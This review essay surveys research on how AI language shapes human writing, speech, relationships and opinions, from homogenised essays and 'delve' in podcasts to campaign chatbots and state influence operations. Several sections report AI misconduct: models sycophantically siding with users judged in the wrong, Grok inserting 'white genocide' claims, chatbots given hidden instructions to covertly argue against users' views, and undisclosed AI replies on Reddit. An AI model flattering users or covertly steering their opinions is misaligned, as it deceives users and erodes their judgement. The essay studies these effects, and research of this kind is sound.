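An AI assistant can shift people's writing style even if nobody slants it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour any culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

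The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then scored how similar the texts were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To measure how far each group had moved towards the other, they compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. With AI, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards Americans' unassisted style, and Americans' writing moved 0.12 towards Indians'.

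A simple program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails, which don't mention cultural topics such as biryani or Bollywood, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time because 36 of the 65 people with AI were Indian. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the assistant reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

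The essays written with AI seem to have lost cultural detail. One Indian participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, along with cows and earthen lamps. Another, with AI, also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but filled out the essay with family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Essays about biryani written with AI mentioned "rich flavors" instead of regional recipes.

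Both groups wrote faster with the assistant. Indians accepted more of its suggestions, but they had to modify them more often and gained less speed from each one.

The evidence for a change in content is weaker than the evidence for a change in style. Three of the essays Indian participants wrote with AI named sushi as a favourite food, compared with none of those they wrote without it, and Christmas was about equally common in both groups. The similarity scores are also less certain than they look. The score of 0.48 comes from 2,784 pairs of texts, but only 53 people wrote them, and the statistical test treated every pair as independent. The study doesn't show whether anyone kept the style after the suggestions stopped.

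### ChatGPT's words in conversation

Unscripted speech offers a way to check this, because speakers can't press a key to accept a suggestion. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed podcasts published up to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) in which at least two people took turns and a program classified the talk as spontaneous.

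To identify ChatGPT's favourite words, the researchers had GPT models polish texts written before its release and recorded which words became more common. "Delve" came top. They then had to estimate how often podcasters would have said it if ChatGPT had never appeared, for which they used a technique called the synthetic control method:

1. They calculated the share of episodes each month in which someone said "delve".
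2. They looked for comparison words, leaving out the 20 closest to "delve" in meaning, which ChatGPT might also have affected, and any that ChatGPT itself noticeably overuses or avoids.
3. They kept the 100 words whose popularity had followed the most similar path in the six years before the release.
4. A program blended these words in the proportions that best reproduced the record of "delve" over those years.
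5. They continued the same blend past November 2022 and compared it with how often people really said "delve".
6. They repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, to see how often such a gap appears by chance.

In the period 13 to 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was an estimated 44% higher than the blend predicted, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. At 44%, if the blend predicted that 100 episodes in 10,000 would contain the word, 144 would. None of the 100 comparison words differed as much from its own blend's prediction.

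The rise in "delve" didn't last. By the last six months of data, the word was 15% below its predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. The decline began around the time people started mocking the word as a sign of ChatGPT and OpenAI made GPT-4o, which uses it less, free to everyone. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than predicted.

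This is the sort of baseline that Liapis and Panagopoulos ask for, and it makes the rise of "delve" unlikely to be a coincidence. The evidence for a general change in speech is weaker. "Delve" rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result was borderline. It rose by only 9% in the sample of all subjects and fell by 7% in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, but only 13 of those increases were clear, and two words clearly declined. Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become rarer.

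It is also uncertain how the words reached the speakers. The researchers could not tell from the podcasts who used ChatGPT, and a guest could have picked up "meticulous" from an AI-edited article or a colleague. The sample probably includes some scripted talk, because the program that detects spontaneous speech is about 90% accurate. When the researchers tested various earlier release dates for ChatGPT, they found no change in the use of words typical of ChatGPT, which supports their explanation. But the change was sharpest when they set the date to September 2023, ten months after the real release. This could reflect gradual adoption or some other influence that began in 2023. ChatGPT may also have altered the use of the comparison words, which would distort the estimate.

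An experiment with 496 people tested whether people adopt a chatbot's words after talking to it. Participants played 12 rounds of a game in which GPT-4o described one of six pictures, and they had to identify the picture and then describe it aloud themselves. For each participant, the chatbot always used the same word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the other word in the pair in 23%. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

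Yakura and colleagues interpret this as a lasting change in people's active vocabulary. However, participants were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, so they may have reused words that had worked in it. When asked only which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. People pick up each other's words in conversation to a similar degree, but with chatbots, millions of people are talking to the same few models.

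### Which of these is manipulation?

Naaman calls biased autocomplete "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Under most of the philosophical accounts, it would be manipulation if a company used it to influence opinions as the researchers did, since this would closely resemble the shop's hidden instruction to recommend its own brand.

The failed warnings pose a problem for defining manipulation as hidden influence. Participants who knew about the bias shifted their views as much as those who didn't, yet on a simple reading of the definition, only those who didn't know were manipulated. A defender of the definition could reply that the warned participants knew about the bias but couldn't see it affecting them. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that disclosing a bias doesn't settle whether its influence is hidden.

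The change in Indian writers' style is harder to classify. Most definitions would not count it as manipulation, because nobody intended it. Even Klenk's indifference view may not cover it, because GPT-4o's suggestions served the goal of finishing a sentence, and making the sentence sound American was a by-product. Klenk's account based on injustice might cover it, if the dominance of American text in training data is unjust. Of these results, this one bears most directly on social hierarchy, because one group's way of writing became the default for another.

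Participants almost never noticed that they had picked up "mug" from a chatbot, but it would be odd to call this manipulation, because it gave them no false belief or worse reason for doing anything. So an influence isn't manipulative just because people don't notice it. Words that carry a judgement could be different. Someone who learns to say "tax relief" instead of "tax cut" may also start to think of taxes as a burden. Researchers could test this by repeating the picture game with loaded pairs of words and asking participants for their opinions afterwards.

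## Experiments on how AI language changes relations between people

People who pick up a chatbot's wording or opinions may then treat each other differently. This is the third link between AI-generated text and social hierarchy. Researchers have tested it with suggested replies, advice about quarrels, AI mediators and job applications. AI help can make strangers like each other more and bring a group's opinions closer, but flattering advice makes people less willing to apologise than critical advice does. Very few experiments measure whether anyone gains or loses status or power.

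### Suggested replies

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. They independently randomized whether each person saw Google's short canned replies as suggestions. Nobody could tell whether a message they received was a suggestion. Suggestions made up 14.3% of the messages, and people with access to them sent about 10% more messages per minute.

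Afterwards, participants rated their partners. The researchers compared the partners of people who had suggestions with the partners of people who didn't, then scaled up the difference according to how many suggested replies the first group of partners received. They did this because comparing heavy users of the suggestions with light users would be misleading, since friendlier people might use more of them. By this method, using more suggestions made people seem more cooperative and likeable to their partners but had no detectable effect on how dominant they seemed.

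Suspicion had the opposite association. The more participants thought their partner was using suggestions, the less cooperative and likeable they found the partner, and the more dominant. This held after the researchers accounted for how much the partner actually used them. The suspicions were mostly poor guesses. Their correlation with actual use was 0.22, so actual use explained only about 5% of the variation in suspicion. But the researchers did not randomly assign suspicion, and participants may have suspected partners who were curt for other reasons.

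Hohenstein and colleagues think the positive language in suggestions improved the ratings. Their second experiment, with 291 pairs, only partly supports this. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions did, but Google's ordinary suggestions didn't make conversations reliably more positive than having no suggestions. Faster replies might also have improved the ratings, since a quick answer can seem attentive.

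There seems to be no direct replication with language models. The closest later experiment, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested whether suggested messages affect whom people choose to talk to. Its 711 American participants discussed a divisive political topic in groups of three or four and could switch groups after each of four short rounds. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o that firmly restated their own position, while others received suggestions that also acknowledged what other group members thought and looked for common ground.

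The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which ranges from −1 to 1. This correlation fell by 0.135 with the conciliatory suggestions and stayed level or rose slightly without AI. Hardly anyone changed their mind about the topic, so the drop came from who stayed in a group with whom. The one-sided suggestions didn't reliably change the correlation, but they widened the gap between groups' average opinions.

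A further group saw a written reminder to be conciliatory instead of suggested messages, and the reminder had no detectable effect on segregation. This could mean that people need the wording and not just the advice. But the researchers ran this group in May 2026, about nine months after the others, so the comparison isn't properly randomised.

Participants sent 96% of the suggestions they accepted unedited, and those who relied on suggestions more sent more messages overall. This may be because talkative people are keener on suggestions, but accepting a suggestion is also quicker than typing a message. An AI assistant could therefore give its heaviest users a larger share of the conversation in a real meeting or group chat, even if it made everyone more polite.

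### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots can also affect a relationship when only one person in it uses them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask chatbots for advice about a conflict. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. For example, if a user describes making someone wait out of spite, an affirming reply might help them go through with it, while a critical one would explain the harm.

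On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action in 39% of their answers. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points, since its charts label the figure as the difference from the human rate, and would put the models at about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

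These rates exaggerate how often a user would hear open approval. For the general requests and the harmful acts, they exclude replies that didn't clearly take a side, which left a typical model with only 885 replies to the general requests. In the Reddit comparison, the human rate is 0% because the researchers selected posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. A fuller test would include posts where the community backed the author, to see whether the models can tell the two apart. Still, an adviser does poorly if it sides with half of the people the community judged to be in the wrong. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently.

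Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in all three then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

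| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right (affirming minus critical) | Willingness to make amends (affirming minus critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict; reply warm or machine-like | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict; reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people knew the history and had probably already made up their minds. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those with a critical adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with an affirming one.

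Every participant received either approval or disapproval, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The researchers left out a neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the chatbot also had only the participant's side of the story. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them reluctance to apologise might be reasonable.

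The affirming replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why they reduced participants' wish to make amends. A friendlier tone made no difference to participants' judgements. Participants trusted advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. They also rated the affirming replies as better and were more willing to return for more advice, so a company that tunes its chatbot on users' ratings has little reason to make it more critical.

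A person with power over someone else can usually refuse to apologise without the serious consequences a subordinate would often face. Flattery might therefore do more harm when the user is the boss. The experiments didn't compare bosses with subordinates, and they recorded only one person's intentions, not how the other person fared.

### Mediators and minority views

An AI that hears everyone might avoid this problem. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked with groups of about five people in the UK on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

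1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system held a simulated election to choose among them.
4. Members ranked the leading drafts and privately criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements in response, and members voted again.

Group members preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. Discussion through the system also brought members' opinions closer together. The larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion in full agreement rose from 23% to 39%. Opinions didn't converge in groups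 whose members only read each other's views.

Agreement could come at the expense of the minority, so the researchers estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statements. They used numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions would match each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the criticism, which was slightly more than their share of the group.

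Minority views therefore kept their weight in the text, but the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in only 20–26%. This may be because the majority had better arguments or because people wanted to agree with the group. A position on a line also can't show whether the minority's reasons were kept, and outside raters saw no difference in how well the machine and human statements included the minority view.

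"Minority" here means the group with fewer people. Everyone wrote in private and every simulated vote counted equally, so a shy tenant and a confident landlord would have had the same say. This is an advantage of the procedure, but it also means the experiment can't show what an AI does in a conversation where people know who is in charge.

AI facilitators in live discussions seem to affect how groups talk more than what they decide. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member held different facts, so a group could find the best city only by pooling them. A GPT-4o facilitator got the least active members to contribute more, and groups shared more information. But neither the AI nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. AI facilitators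 may not make people feel more included either. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), members of groups deciding how to allocate money to charity felt about as well heard with an AI facilitator as without one.

### Three seniors and a junior

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied groups whose members had unequal rank. They divided 96 people into groups of four and randomly made three members of each group seniors and one a junior. The groups had to promote a team leader and choose a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior to prefer a bolder one.

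Each group worked either without AI or with one of two kinds of AI help. With the first, an AI joined the chat every eight turns and questioned the emerging consensus. With the second, the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The researchers expected juniors to feel safer with the second kind because the seniors couldn't tell the junior's objections from the AI's.

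Juniors felt less safe speaking up when the AI relayed their views, with an average safety rating of 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI. They also felt more marginalised and less influential. The AI that only raised its own objections had little effect on their sense of safety and made them more satisfied with the decision. Seniors' ratings barely changed with either kind of AI, and final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

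Interviews suggest that the relay failed because people discounted messages from an AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the group dismissed a message, the junior whose opinion it carried could only watch, unable to defend it as their own. In the sycophancy experiments, by contrast, labelling advice as AI-generated didn't weaken its effect. This may be because people use the source as an excuse to dismiss messages they dislike. Many people in those experiments read that they had behaved well, whereas the relayed messages were meant to make a majority with power reconsider.

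The evidence is thin, because only 24 people played juniors and their rank lasted for one session. The paper's claim that the relay increased juniors' participation is also weakly supported. Juniors sent no more messages than before, and although they typed more characters, that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Even so, this is one of the few experiments that measure power between people. Hohenstein and colleagues asked how dominant a partner seemed, but their participants were strangers of equal rank. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) studied real differences in rank by placing a robot in discussions between one experienced doctor and two students or junior doctors. As its title states, the robot reduced the superior's dominance, but the researchers planned for only ten groups, and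 a robot in the room differs from text on a screen. Lee and colleagues fairly describe the effect of AI-mediated communication on power structures as relatively underexplored. None of these experiments followed a real manager and employee over months or tested whether AI-written words affected a promotion.

### Writing help for jobseekers

Hiring is a more practical setting for testing status, because an employer's decision has consequences for the applicant. Researchers can also use it to test the argument that writing help makes hierarchies less steep.

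Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, ran a field experiment with nearly half a million new jobseekers in an online labour market. A randomly selected group got software that suggested spelling and grammar corrections to their résumés but didn't write any text for them. According to the published version, employers hired the assisted jobseekers 8% more often and at 10% higher wages, and there was no evidence that employers were less satisfied with them afterwards. The errors had apparently been keeping people from getting work they could do well. Two of the researchers consulted for the marketplace.

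This supports part of the levelling argument, since people with errors in their writing have the most to gain from corrections. But the averages don't show whether people who write English as a second language, or who speak a nonstandard variety of it, gained more than others. The assisted jobseekers were also competing with people who had no help, so their advantage might disappear if everyone had the software. Suppose employers have exactly 208 jobs to fill, and hire 108 of 1,000 assisted applicants and 100 of 1,000 unassisted ones. If everyone had the software, each group would get about 104 jobs.

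Language models have brought the labour market closer to that situation. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but this didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters pay little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written by a person more highly. People who could write well without help therefore regained some of their advantage, much as Bourdieu's theory would predict.

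In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found a similar change on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay more for someone whose application closely fitted the job before language models, but not afterwards. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable. A tailored letter used to show that the applicant had made an effort, but now it shows very little.

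This may help or hurt people of lower status, depending on what employers look at instead of letters. A short test of the work could help a skilled applicant who writes badly. If employers rely on past reviews, famous universities or personal contacts, newcomers could be worse off than when employers still gave weight to a careful letter.

### The cost of seeming to use AI

Readers may also think less of writers for using AI. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that people see messages as less sincere and less effortful when they believe AI was involved, particularly in emotional contexts. Readers seem to object less to the technology than to people handing over work they should have done themselves. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that readers learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled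 as AI-assisted. A kind letter, for example, is weaker evidence that its writer is kind when it carries that label.

Managers appear to expect this reaction. In four studies with 2,507 participants, *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) found that leaders were reluctant to let an AI assistant talk to employees for them, especially about sensitive matters, mainly because they felt their role required them to show they cared. The reluctance was specific to AI rather than to delegating conversations in general. The studies measured leaders' willingness to delegate, so they don't show whether employees would respect leaders less for doing it.

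The penalty isn't universal. Most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* saw using AI to plan a conversation as a sign of effort, although a few found it insincere. One woman was moved almost to tears when she learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. All the interviewees used AI this way themselves, which probably made them more forgiving. The mother was also putting more effort into the conversation, whereas a colleague who accepts a finished reply may be using AI to avoid that work.

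In most exchanges, the reader has to guess which of these happened. Participants in Hohenstein and colleagues' experiment guessed poorly, so some people are probably penalized without having used AI. People who learned the word "delve" at school might be among them.

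## Field experiments and records of real use

In laboratory experiments on AI persuasion, researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it, which ensures that a persuasive conversation takes place. People in ordinary life choose their own topics and can ignore any message. The few experiments in more realistic settings have mostly found much smaller effects. Records from elections and propaganda campaigns show many attempts to persuade people with AI, but they rarely show whether anyone changed their mind.

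### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to notice, but a company might push an opinion more subtly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, tests how well this would work.

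Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other features of commercial chatbots, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do this in only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against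 their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| Change towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points, in an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 | 21 |

The margin of error runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations for the covert effect, and from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points for the imaginary vote. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

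One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the covert group had never seen it mentioned. The researchers then showed all participants an economics story and some suggested questions about money, which reduced that share to 40%.

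A shortage of openings can't explain the whole gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's side at least once by 51 percentage points. If only those people changed their views, their average change was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but it didn't persuade them more. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the laboratory finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many facts.

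The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect straight after the conversation, whereas the covert arguments could be weeks old by the time their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the average. That figure is only suggestive, because recent openings weren't randomly assigned. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

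Secrecy doesn't seem to be what weakened the covert arguments. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. These participants' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations compared with those of people who heard a balanced account, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore be quite persuasive once people are discussing the topic.

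The main experiment is therefore a better test of a chatbot that has to steer a conversation towards a topic than of one that slants its answers to questions people already ask. The customer who wanted a vacuum cleaner raised the subject herself, so the shop's chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to discuss it. People bring up politics with chatbots much less often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, just before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation.

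Velez and colleagues argue that a company would also lose business if its chatbot pushed harder, because users would notice and leave. Participants with the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Both differences were a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But they trusted their chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The consent form had also warned everyone that they might meet persuasive information, which could have made them more alert than ordinary users. It therefore seems that a company would lose little business through persuasion this subtle, though it would probably lose more with a pushier chatbot. When the researchers generated openly persuasive replies to some of the same user messages, a program that predicts users' preferences scored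 them lower than the covert ones.

### Two experiments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit users without asking for their consent. They used AI to write replies in r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The replies covered subjects from dangerous dog breeds to the housing crisis, and readers believed that other users had written them.

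*Why I'm Thankful for an Unethical Study*, a 2025 opinion piece in Fast Company, describes the comments as extremely effective at changing minds. The researchers decided not to publish their full findings, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was or whether the comparison behind it was fair. Even a large effect would be hard to generalize, because people who post in this forum have asked to hear the other side. That makes them much more like participants in a persuasion experiment than like people scrolling through a feed.

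The university's ethics committee disapproved of the study, and Reddit appeared to be pursuing legal action. The main objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. The forum's rules also require users to disclose AI-generated posts and to argue about views they hold, and Fast Company adds that the researchers were advocating positions that weren't their own. That last complaint seems the weakest, since debaters also argue for assigned positions. It still has some force because a debater's audience knows about the assignment, while the forum's users were wrong about who was speaking and why.

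The objections leave researchers with a practical problem. Asking for consent mostly limits a study to people who are willing to be in experiments and puts them on guard, but experimenting without consent subjects people to the same manipulation the research is meant to warn them about.

Asking for consent can greatly narrow the sample in a field experiment. Foote and colleagues steered chatbots to talk with Reddit users about their toxic comments. The researchers approached the moderators of 58 communities, and seven took part. They then contacted users whose comments had been removed for toxicity. About 12% responded, and 893 people joined the experiment between August 2023 and April 2024.

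Many conversations were short or superficial, and 21% included some hostility. With some chatbot approaches, hostility fell as low as 11% or self-reflection rose as high as 38%, but no approach significantly reduced participants' toxic comments.

One possible reason is that participants with a more hostile record, who had the most to change, were less likely to have a positive conversation. Foote and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that over two-thirds of the accounts that post extremely toxic comments do so only occasionally. Many participants would probably have behaved well the next month anyway, which left little room for improvement and made any improvement hard to detect. The trial also used early models, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from current chatbots. It does show that a thoughtful conversation is poor evidence of changed behaviour, since a researcher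 who had read only the transcripts might have called the trial a success.

### Campaign texts and advertisements

Some candidates in the November 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. One was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" but says he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them. These chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day.

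NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaign chatbots, which companies train to sound like the candidate, are meant to persuade voters but also collect information about what each one wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages. A campaign could therefore benefit from a conversation even if it doesn't change the voter's mind. Some people in the political texting business expected AI to transform campaigning, while others thought voters would find the messages as annoying as ever.

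After the election, the economics writer Karthik Tadepalli collected some results in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is much longer than the roughly 14 minutes of a laboratory conversation, although an hour-long exchange of texts can contain very few words.

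Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, according to Tadepalli, and conceded that the ads weren't very effective. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because a viewer can't question an ad or tell it which argument matters. In the laboratory, models persuaded people substantially more in conversation than the same models did with a single written message.

The reply rate and the spending don't show what recipients would have thought without the messages, and even a campaign that wins can't tell from the result whether its chatbot helped. A campaign could find out fairly cheaply by not texting a random tenth of its list and surveying both groups afterwards.

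### Fake accounts and false fronts

Covert campaigns hide who is behind the messages they produce with AI. OpenAI describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant identities to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The same accounts also used ChatGPT to write code for automatic logins and to polish the operators' reports on their work.

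Fake accounts can also serve companies' interests. Tadepalli mentions an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China.

Most such posts seem to reach few people. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the online network analysis company Graphika, finds that some AI-enabled campaigns rely on large amounts of repetitive, low-quality content and get minimal engagement. Engagement here means public figures such as likes and shares, which don't count people who read a post without responding, but an account with no followers still can't change many minds directly.

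Investigators often rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far their material spreads beyond their own accounts. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute published an index of national sovereignty that praised Russia and listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, most posts had few views, and OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of level three, which means there are some signs that real audiences have noticed.

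OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two campaigns in October 2026. In one, Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what the center published was these employees' own research.

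Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to help forge documents that looked like leaks and script audio recordings. At least some of the campaign's false stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes one case in which the operators claimed to have posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools in Peru, instructing them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament.

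OpenAI rated this campaign at level five, its highest rating for any campaign it had disrupted. The rating shows that the material spread, but not that it made any reader think less of Ukraine. The operators' own reports can't establish this either, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the spread. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the operators use its models to write campaign material. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. The fake email would have been just as easy to write by hand. It probably spread because it exploited an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians and seemed to come from a government office.

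In the second campaign, Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles at level four and the comments at level two.

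Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Once it was published, readers had the outlet's reputation as a reason to trust it. Bot Mutiny notes that, among the 30 covert campaigns OpenAI has exposed, those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

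### Is AI persuasion missing?

Tadepalli argues that persuasion by AI in politics and on social media hardly exists outside experiments. If chatbots persuade better than expert humans, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use them, the results should be visible by now. Instead, Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and lost badly. A late swing towards them would have made them beat the polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign propaganda did no better. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on the subject got above level two.

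Tadepalli attributes the gap to the experimental conditions. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source, while a voter at home can delete the text. Simon reaches a similar conclusion and also thinks attention is the main obstacle. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously, writing that AI "probably" doesn't outperform professionals outside the lab and that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

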